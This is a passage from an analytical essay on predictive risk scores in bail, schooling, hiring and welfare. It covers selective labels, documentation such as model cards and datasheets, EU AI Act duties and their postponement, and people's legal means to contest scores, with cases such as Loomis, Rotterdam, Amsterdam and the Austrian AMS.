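Comparing a model with officials who make real decisions is harder, because their decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. When an American judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court if released.

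Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 of them, and six miss their court date. A model trained on these records would give each of the 100 a 10% risk of missing court. But perhaps the judge jailed the other 40 because of how they behaved in court, and 14 of them would have missed their dates if released. The average risk is then 20%, and a program that released everyone would cause twice as many missed dates as its builders expected.

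Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of about 555,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a gradient-boosting model on defendants' ages, charges and criminal records, but not their race. Cases there go more or less at random to whichever judge is sitting, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

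Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 do. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 900 and count the 100 the model rates riskiest as jailed. If 50 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 include 100 people who missed court, compared with the strict judge's 120. The researchers don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved, because the model only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known.

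The model did much better than the judges, who had released almost half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%. More than half of those released then missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues later wrote that the result showed the city could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most.

That figure is less secure than the comparison of strict and lenient judges. It involves releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. It also assumes that judges would follow the ranking, and Allegheny's screeners often didn't follow theirs. "Crime" in the main analysis means missing a court date, the only risk that judges were supposed to weigh under New York law. A judge who released a mother of small children despite her high score may have been considering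 the effect on her children, which the target leaves out.

Despite these reservations, I think the study makes it hard to defend the judges' predictions. Mullainathan also notes that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that one judge can treat similar cases differently from day to day.

### Which is easier to inspect?

Kleinberg and colleagues also argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that software can make discrimination easier to prove. Human discrimination is hard to prove because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. In a classic series of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but they denied that the others had influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked. Recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé, and how they weigh what they see is largely unknown.

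Kleinberg and colleagues divide a hiring system into two programs. The screener gives each applicant a score. People give the trainer an outcome to predict, a set of possible features and data from past records, and it produces the screener. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what a screener will do by reading its code. But a court can run it, changing only an applicant's sex to see whether the score changes.

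A court can also examine how a model was trained. Suppose a data-entry firm trains its model to predict hours at work instead of the amount of data entered. Women with more duties at home may then score lower, and the firm would have to defend its choice of what to predict. If the court suspects that the firm deliberately built a poor model that hurts one group, an expert can run another training algorithm on the same records and check whether it produces a much more accurate model. A court can't test a manager's judgment this way, because it can't repeat his career to see what he learned from it.

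I think Kleinberg and colleagues are right about the target and the data but understate how much later modeling choices matter. They call the screener "in some sense the inevitable byproduct of statistical principles" once people have chosen the outcome, features and records. Yet when Bach and colleagues replaced a random forest with gradient boosting on the same German records, about a fifth of the high-risk list changed. A court would therefore also need the tuning records and the rejected models. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that outsiders often have to trust that builders did not look at the test data while building the model.

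Their claim also depends on a condition they state themselves, that the law must require builders to store all of a tool's components, including the training data, and make them available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The claim holds up well where outsiders had the records, as with Allegheny's tool and the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. But most hiring vendors keep their records private, and an applicant who receives a rejection email can't run the screener.

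Human decisions are also easier to examine than the argument implies. Kleinberg and colleagues say that experimenting on the decision maker is impossible with humans, but economists come close by sending fake applications to employers. These experiments can reveal a pattern across many managers but can rarely show why one manager rejected a particular person. Software with complete records is easier to inspect than a manager, but it may be harder to inspect if its owner keeps the records private, since a manager can at least be made to answer questions under oath.

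### Seven failures, and who shares them

Wang and colleagues reject the choice between a flawed person and a better machine. They coin the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they gathered 47 possible examples and studied eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, Allegheny's tool and HireVue's assessments. They checked each for seven failures, most of which also affect decisions people make without software.

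| Failure | Example | Does it affect human judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction doesn't lead to a good decision | A pupil is likely to leave school only because the family is moving | Less, if someone asks the pupil |
| The target isn't what matters | Arrests stand in for crime | Yes, managers also rely on stand-ins |
| The records don't match the people scored | Courts across the US use a tool built on a small sample from Ohio | Yes, though staff experience is usually local |
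| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment | Yes, and people usually predict worse |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged some groups more often | Yes |
| People can't contest the result | Defendants can't correct the records that COMPAS uses | Sometimes |
| People adapt to the measure | Applicants fill résumés with words from the job advert | Yes, interviewees do the same |

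They found at least partial evidence of every failure in every system. But in more than half of the 56 combinations, the evidence was partial or came from a similar system, which they attributed mainly to secretive vendors and a lack of research. They also chose prominent systems, so the results don't show how often scores fail in general. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) does support them on the limits of prediction, though.

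Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate until their developers justify them, and they list 27 questions for developers to answer. I find this persuasive as an argument that developers should have to produce the evidence, but less so as a reason to prefer human judgement, given the right-hand column of the table. They don't propose simply returning to human judgement, either. Their alternatives include fixed categories, such as giving priority to everyone in a certain situation, and a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard.

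### A simple rule in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave pupils in grades 5 to 8 a score estimating their chance of finishing high school on time, based on more than 40 features. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the score in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using data on about 215,000 pupils. The score ranked pupils well, with nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduating on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

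To test whether the label helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off, who had almost the same score but different labels. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by about five percentage points, but the plausible range was from a two-point loss to a twelve-point gain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state never told schools how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what they did. So the label may have failed because the predictions were useless for helping pupils, or because schools had little help to offer.

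Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one on everything in the records and the other only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, spending and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk, the same share that the state labelled high-risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among pupils selected by the full model and 68% among those selected by the school-and-district model.

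They argue that this difference hardly matters. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by five points, it produces the same number of extra graduates whether the pupils started at 61% or 68%. But suppose help instead enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate to do so. Then, for every 100 pupils helped, the full model's list would produce about 4.9 extra graduates and the other list 4.0, so using the individual scores would produce about a fifth more. Wisconsin's records can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

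The school-based rule also overlooks pupils who struggle in good schools. But it needs far less personal data, and the state could respond with smaller classes or better buildings, which it could not provide for one pupil alone. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". It works in Wisconsin because rich and poor families live in different districts, and five schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to somewhere like New York City without further study.

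### One tool for everyone

The Wisconsin scores also had a flaw that affected every district that used them, which is further than any single counsellor could have spread it. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, white pupils scored around 35% and other pupils closer to 60%. Any school that worked down the list would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

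A commercial product can spread its builders' choices across a whole country. In 2017 Epic, a large American health-software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wang and colleagues describe a 2021 study that measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

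Even if hiring software is no worse than the average manager, it can repeat the same mistake at every employer that uses it. Suppose the nurse applies to five hospitals, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If five managers make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is about one in 400. If all five hospitals use the same software and the same cut-off, it is 30%. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but the software rejects the same people every time. Real managers share prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent and the actual difference is smaller.

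A single tool is also easier to correct than the judgment of thousands of doctors. The maker of the hospital score reduced its bias by changing the outcome it predicts, and could in principle give that correction to every customer. But the score had been in use for years before anyone outside the company found the problem.

### The comparison to run

If an agency tests a score only against past records, it learns whether the score beats guessing, but its staff may beat guessing too. It should also compare the score with its own advisers and with a simple rule, with each filling the same number of places. In hiring, the comparison might be with a structured interview.

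Accuracy alone can't settle the matter, because the agency wants coaching to improve people's chances of finding work. A fairly cheap trial could show whether it does. The score, the advisers and a simple rule, such as "longest out of work first", would each choose a quarter of the same job seekers. Everyone chosen by all three would get coaching. The agency would draw lots for the remaining places among people chosen by only one or two, then compare those who got coaching with those who didn't. If coaching raised the chance of finding work by eight percentage points among people only the advisers chose, and by three among people only the score chose, the advisers would be choosing better, even if the model was better at predicting unemployment.

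The agency should also measure something other than the model's target, such as earnings a year later, because counting 28 days of temporary work as success would favour a model trained to predict it. A trial like this withholds coaching from some people who would otherwise have had it, but the agency has too few places for everyone anyway. If it can't assign places by lottery, it can compare results before and after the change, as Allegheny's evaluators did, though the answer will be less certain. If the simple rule does as well as the score, the agency can print the rule on a leaflet, and the nurse can check whether it covers her.

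## Does documentation bring the choices into view?

An agency can document a simple rule almost completely by printing it on a leaflet. A model with 157 features won't fit on one, so researchers and lawmakers have designed longer documents for the same purpose. The nurse would probably never read them, but a journalist, an auditor or a union might read them for her. They could learn that the agency counts four weeks of shifts through a staffing agency as success, that it records nothing about unpaid care, and perhaps that another model would have given her 36%.

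### What builders should write down

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru helped write both of the best-known templates. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first posted in 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. They proposed that a dataset's makers answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what others should and shouldn't use it for. For the nurse's score, the most useful answers would explain which years the records cover, how people came to be in them, and what information is missing.

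*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar one- or two-page record for a trained model. Builders state what the model is for, which uses they did not intend, and what data they used for training and testing. They report test results separately for different groups, and for combinations such as older women. They also explain why they chose their measures of performance and how they set the threshold, if there is one. On an honest card for the nurse's score, the builders would explain that the threshold is 38% because the coaching budget could not cover more people.

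*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) describes a system card as the scorecard from a formal audit with 56 criteria. The criteria, drawn from a literature review and an expert focus group, apply to the data, the model, the code and the system as a whole. AI companies also use the name "system card" for the safety reports they publish with new general-purpose models. A hospital can't learn from that kind of report how its own prompt ranks nurses.

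The table follows the steps in making a score. The last column lists what an outsider still wouldn't know after reading a properly completed datasheet and model card.

| Step | Datasheet | Model card | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Where the recorded outcome came from | Intended use | Which other outcomes the builders considered |
| Features | What each record contains | Short description | What nobody thought of recording |
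| Training population | Period, source and selection of records | Short description | How other years would change the scores |
| Loss | Nothing | Training method | Why each kind of error costs what it does |
| Tuning | Nothing | Final settings | How many settings the builders tried |
| Choice of model | Nothing | Version and test results | Which models lost, and whom they would have flagged |
| Threshold | Nothing | Value and reason | Whose result a different value would change |

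Plain answers in the middle columns can be enough to expose a bad choice. A card for the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have listed "finding patients who need extra care" as the intended use and "total cost" as the target, a few lines apart. Höltgen and Williamson want builders to state which population a model is for, because talk of a "true distribution" lets them leave it vague. A datasheet would only partly meet that request, since it describes the people in the records but not the people the agency will score.

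Neither template covers the alternatives that builders rejected, and this omission can make a good test result misleading. Suppose a builder tests 20 models on the same 500 cases, and each model would be right about 70% of people in the long run. Luck typically moves each result about two percentage points up or down. If the models made independent mistakes, the best of the 20 would typically score about 74%, and the builder would release that model and write 74% on its card. Models trained on the same records make similar mistakes, so the real exaggeration would be smaller, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 models wouldn't know to ask about it.

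### Filing the plan first

Psychologists and medical researchers address a similar problem with preregistration. They file a dated plan of their analysis before they see the results, so readers can later tell which decisions they made in advance. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short template for doing this with predictive models.

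The nurse's agency could file a plan before anyone looked at the test data. In it, the agency would name the target and explain why it preferred that target to, for example, earnings after a year. It would also list the models the builders meant to try, give the rule for picking one, and commit to a threshold or a way of setting it. If the builders later changed their minds, they could say so and explain why. The plan would keep them from presenting a choice they made after seeing the results as one they had always intended, though they could still make a poor choice.

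Preregistration records one set of choices. To show how much those choices mattered, the agency would have to publish results from several defensible sets, as a multiverse analysis does. Suppose it planned 12 models, combining three model types, two sets of training years and two sets of features. It could agree to keep every model whose ROC-AUC was within 0.01 of the best. If seven qualified, it could publish how many job seekers were on the coaching list under all seven and how many under only some. The nurse's file could show that five of the seven scored her above the threshold and two below it.

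Both methods work only for choices that builders recognise as choices. Builders who don't think of a package's default setting as a choice won't list it as an option, and a plan with two sets of features will not include the nurse's father if both sets come from the same benefit records. People outside the team are more likely to notice these gaps, so an agency would gain more from publishing its plan for comment than from keeping it private.

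### The European duties, and their postponement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires detailed documentation for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and some systems that control access to essential public services as examples. A score that rations coaching at a public employment service would probably count too. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the documentation must exist before a system reaches the market, and the organisation that develops the system must keep it up to date.

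The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires much more information than a model card contains. Providers must describe their key design choices and the "rationale and assumptions" behind them, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs they made to meet the law's requirements. They must explain how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data, why their performance measures are appropriate, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. They must also keep signed and dated test reports. *Annex IV* doesn't require a list of rejected models, although an inspector might find traces of them in the test logs.

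The public will see much less. Providers have to enter their systems in an EU database, which will be mostly open to everyone under the European Commission's *Article 71*. The Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to submit items such as the intended purpose and instructions for use, but only "a basic and concise description" of the data and operating logic. Public bodies that use a system must add summaries of their impact assessments. Private employers don't have to register, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database. The nurse might therefore find a résumé-ranking product in the database, but not learn whether the hospital she applied to uses it.

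None of this documentation is compulsory yet for the systems in question. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits. It cites, among other reasons, delays in preparing the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

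Providers probably have little to register before December 2027, because the new law postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, though not the section on registration itself.

Systems already in use will have even longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one copy of a product before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without the new paperwork until it changes the design significantly. Vendors of hiring tools therefore have a reason to launch early and then change little. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The nurse's agency could wait until then if it kept its present model.

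The amendment also reduced what some providers must publish. Some systems in sensitive areas avoid the high-risk label because their providers judge that they pose no significant risk. These providers must still register, and the original law made them publish a short summary of their grounds. Now they publish only which legal condition they rely on, though authorities can request the full assessment. The change has a limited effect on scores, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

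The same law, however, lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator when they need it for their work. An equality body investigating the agency's score could read the reasons that the nurse can't see.

### Registers in the Netherlands and Britain

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in 2022, before the EU set up its own, and the Dutch experience suggests that many systems may never be registered. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across central government and found only 5% of them in the register. Government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

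Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that includes a field for the alternatives an agency considered. Most templates handle alternatives poorly, and on paper the British form does this better than the EU database. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the form, but in January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could find only 33 published records. Both the British and EU registers have grown since. The number of records in either register doesn't show how many of the missing systems score people, because a department may also use AI for other tasks, such as summarising letters.

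### How much do people fill in?

Voluntary documents tend to be most thorough on the topics that are easiest to write about. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about one in six covered the model's limitations, and slightly fewer covered evaluation. Many of those models are hobby projects that will never be used to score people, so the figures are a guide to what builders find natural to write rather than to what agencies document.

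New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to replace or substantially assist hiring decisions. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates or scores between sexes and between racial groups, but it doesn't check whether the tool predicts good work.

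For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software substantially assists its decisions. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may think the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. An employer whose audit turns out badly also has a motive to decide that the law doesn't apply.

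The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. So low a number is to be expected, since applicants seldom know that software scored them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. City helpline staff also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools.

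The law has led some employers to publish figures that would not otherwise exist. But it has revealed very little about most employers, because the duty to publish depends on their own judgement and on complaints from people who don't know they have grounds to complain.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two Dutch cities that tried to predict welfare fraud give a better idea of what openness can achieve. From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of fraud or error, and staff called in those near the top for investigation. The local audit office criticised the system in 2021, and the city suspended it that year.

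Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, had been requesting such systems from governments across Europe. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a working model, and in 2023 Lighthouse and *WIRED* published their findings. The gradient-boosting model had 500 decision trees and 315 features, and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Its features included age, sex, children, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' notes about a person's behaviour and appearance.

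The journalists ran invented people through the model and changed their details. Being a woman, having children and struggling with Dutch all raised the score. For some of the caseworkers' notes, the model used only whether a note existed, so a comment that somebody was keen to make progress counted the same as one saying they were not. Experts who looked at the test results judged the model barely better than guessing.

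A thorough datasheet should have mentioned how the city coded the notes, if whoever did the coding thought it worth mentioning. A short public entry of the kind the EU will require would probably have listed welfare files and caseworkers as sources of the system's data. Outsiders found the effects of the features because they could run the model. But the system was suspended two years before the journalists' report, after an official auditor with inside access raised concerns. The people affected learned from the report what had happened, and other cities got a warning, but the report did not stop the system.

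Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its Smart Check was meant to pick out new welfare applications that deserved closer examination, as caseworkers already did. The builders used 15 features and left out sex, nationality and other sensitive attributes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a reader can see how each one affects the score. They trained it on roughly 3,400 past investigations and had outside consultants review it. The city also consulted its Participation Council, which includes people on welfare, and the council objected to the whole idea.

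When the builders tested the model for bias, they found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. They gave some training records more weight and others less until the gap had mostly closed. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating, and it didn't reduce the number of investigations, as the city had hoped it would.

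The city ended the project after spending about half a million euros, and let journalists examine the model and its results. This is about as much openness as anyone could ask of a public body, but it did not make the score work. It was useful because the city had said in advance what Smart Check was supposed to improve and had compared it with its own staff, so it could tell that the score had failed. Stopping also had a drawback that the documents don't cover, because applications went back to caseworkers, whose reasons nobody has studied in such detail.

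Amsterdam's decision to stop during a pilot is unusual. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 of them, the owner abandoned the system, mostly after it was in use. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home-care hours of disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nobody in the state administration could explain why one beneficiary's hours were cut. Getting rid of the algorithm took three years, a court ruling, legal advocates and press coverage. In other cases, owners ignored their critics or tried to discredit them.

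Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public information to reconstruct them, so their study can't show whether documented systems are abandoned sooner than undocumented ones. It does suggest that information has to reach somebody with the power to act on it. In Rotterdam that was the audit office, and in Amsterdam it was the city itself.

### Four objections

An agency could publish its target, training population, threshold and rejected models while keeping its weights private. Agencies often argue that people will game a score if they know how it works, and for some features that is a real risk. An applicant who learns that a résumé ranker counts certain words will add them, and someone planning to defraud a welfare office would like to know which answers trigger a check. But nobody can exploit most of the choices discussed here. The nurse can't change her age, and knowing that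 the agency trained on data from 2021 to 2023, or that it rejected a random forest, wouldn't help her get a different score.

Vendors object that documentation gives away trade secrets, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris accept that transparency can conflict with property rights. The EU handles this by sending the detailed documents to regulators and the concise ones to the public. This protects vendors, but the public then depends on regulators having the time and skill to read the detailed documents, and New York's experience is discouraging on that point. The objection is also weaker for hiring tools, because the client often chooses the target, such as what counts as a good nurse.

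Lawmakers worry most about cost. The Digital Omnibus attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and unprepared national authorities. It lets small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, use a simplified documentation form. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Documenting everything on the full list is a lot of work for a small firm. But much of the expense comes from reconstructing decisions afterward, and a team that logs each model as it trains it can list the rejected ones at almost no extra cost. Writing down the reasons is harder to automate. Gebru and colleagues didn't want it automated, because they hoped that answering the questions would make people think.

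The last objection is that documentation can give a score more unearned authority. Gursoy and Kakadiaris list greater trust among the benefits of transparency, but trust is only a benefit if the system deserves it. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads tended to rise afterwards, though the models had not changed. Users may simply have found the models easier to use. An employer can also advertise that its hiring tool has had an independent bias audit, even though the audit never examined whether the tool works.

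How much documentation reveals these choices probably depends on what it contains. A model card that gives one accuracy figure for each group makes the nurse's 41% look more like a measurement than it would on its own. If the card also reported that seven models had passed the same test, and that two of them would have qualified her for coaching, her adviser would find it harder to present the 41% as a simple measurement of her chances.

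## Can the person who is scored contest the result?

Suppose the nurse gets the agency's documentation and learns that two of its seven qualifying models would have put her on the coaching list. To get coaching, she still needs someone to reconsider the decision, and what that person has to do depends on what she asks for.

The nurse could ask for an explanation of why she got this score. Her adviser might say that nursing raised it and four years without paid work lowered it. She could ask for recourse, which is what she would have to change to get a different result. A bank might tell a rejected borrower that paying off €2,000 of debt would be enough. For the nurse, recourse would be absurd, because her agency coaches the people with the lowest scores, so she would have to make her own prospects worse to get coaching. Or she could contest the decision, arguing that the score is wrong or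 that the agency shouldn't have used it this way, and demanding a new decision.

An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it covers what they object to. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines explaining as giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding, and adds that the information an audience needs depends on its goals. A list of the features that affected the nurse's score doesn't help her if she objects to the agency counting four weeks of agency shifts as success.

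### What there is to challenge

She has at least five possible complaints, and the existing procedures deal with them very unevenly.

| What she challenges | Her argument | What she can use |
|---|---|---|
| An input | Her file lists her as a care assistant, not a nurse | A right to correct personal data in Europe, or to dispute a credit report in the United States |
| The abstraction | Nothing in the file shows why she stopped work | The adviser's goodwill |
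| The choice of model | Two of seven good models would have flagged her | No right of her own, though a regulator or court might look into it |
| The threshold | 38% reflects the budget, not what she needs | Discrimination law, if the cut-off hurts a protected group, and otherwise politics |
| The use of prediction | The agency should ask what would help her | European limits on automated decisions, if the software effectively decides |

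Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have incomplete data about themselves completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The nurse could therefore have a paragraph about her father added to her file, but her score would stay at 41% because the model has no feature that could represent it.

### Rodriguez and Loomis

Even a challenge to an input can fail if the formula is secret. In 2016 a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, whom COMPAS had scored as high-risk. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that Rodriguez checked the questionnaire behind the score and thought an official had been plainly wrong to answer yes to a question about whether he seemed to have notable disciplinary problems. He then asked other prisoners about their answers and found one whose form was almost the same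 apart from that question, and whose score was much lower.

Comparing similar forms wasn't proof, because two men with similar forms may differ in something else the formula uses, such as age. Rodriguez needed the formula's weights to show the board how much the answer had affected his score, but COMPAS's maker, then called Northpointe, treated them as a trade secret. The question also asked for an official's impression, so he had no record that could refute the answer. He got parole in 2017, at a later hearing, without a corrected score.

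Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because the formula was secret and he couldn't check the score's accuracy. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the software shouldn't have taken his sex into account.

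In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Wisconsin judges reasoned that the report drew on public records and his own answers, which he could check, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But they barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports to carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups.

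So the court protected Loomis's ability to challenge the inputs but nothing else in the table. A defendant can confirm that every answer on the form is right and still not know how heavily his age counted. The warnings don't help much, since a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable doesn't learn whether it is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

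Loomis's complaint about individual sentencing belongs in the last row of the table, the objection to using prediction at all. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) connects it to judges' long-standing reluctance to decide liability on statistics alone. If an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time says that an Uber hit a pedestrian, a court may well hold Uber liable. If the only evidence is that 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers, it probably won't, although the probability is the same. One reason for this reluctance is that people should be able to affect what happens to them by how they behave. If 99% of a concert's audience sneaked in, and prosecutors could charge anyone who attended on the basis of that figure, buying a ticket would not protect a person from being charged.

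Geddes doesn't conclude that courts should give up risk scores. The argument is much stronger for punishment than for coaching. Refusing someone a training place doesn't blame them, and the agency has to ration places somehow. But the argument does apply to features like the nurse's age, which she couldn't control.

### What European law offers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*). Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give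 their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

For years companies could avoid all this by splitting the work, with one firm producing the score and another acting on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score but described its methods only in general terms, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank didn't know how it worked and SCHUFA didn't have to tell her.

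The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose scores a hospital follows closely, but this has not been tested because the case was about credit.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an agency must tell people. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or the court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation; Wisconsin did not require this in Loomis's case.

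The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to recourse, but it leaves out most of what the builders chose. The nurse could learn that she would have scored 50% with two years away from work instead of four, and still not know what the model was built to predict or that the agency had rejected a model that gave her 36%.

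Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the new rulings on 28 May 2025. According to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, someone had asked a credit agency for their data in 2018 and received three pages. The agency denied making automated decisions, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02, meaning very good creditworthiness, in 2016 and 2018. The court rejected the agency's trade-secret defence because it had never specified which information was secret, and gave it four weeks to provide a proper account. The decision came almost six and a half years after the complaint, and it entitled the person only to the information they would need before they could contest a score.

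### When an adviser has the final say

The legal dispute over the Austrian job-seeker score, which sorted people into three groups for support, lasted five years and centred on whether the decisions were "solely" automated. The data protection authority stopped the score in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, the authority thought that the employment service had no legal power to profile people this way, and that the score could amount to an automated decision because advisers had only non-binding guidelines on how to treat it. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the employment service because its advisers made the final decision.

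The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA ruling and then overturned that judgment in December 2023. It found that the service could process the data in general, but that a decision could still count as automated even if an adviser made the final choice. Article 22 applied if the score largely determined which group a person was placed in, and instructing staff not to accept the result unquestioningly was not enough to rule that out. No Austrian law authorised such decisions with the safeguards the article requires. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the judgment as classing the score as an automated decision, and criticise the court for not explaining why. But the judges sent the case back, so the lower court could still find that the score did not determine the outcome.

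On 1 September 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court (BVwG) ruled in favour of the Public Employment Service (AMS). Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports the court's finding that advisers kept full authority and could override the score using other information. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had already had to delete everything in autumn 2020, including development work it valued at about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, complained of public prejudgment and said that the service would not revive the project.

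Under the winning argument, Article 22 doesn't apply if the adviser decides, so job seekers lose its right to contest the decision. Two agencies might both refuse the nurse coaching because of her 41%. At the first, the software sends the refusal, and she can challenge it as an automated decision. At the second, an adviser looks at the screen for ten seconds and clicks "accept". If that agency persuades a court that he was free to do otherwise, she can't challenge the refusal under Article 22.

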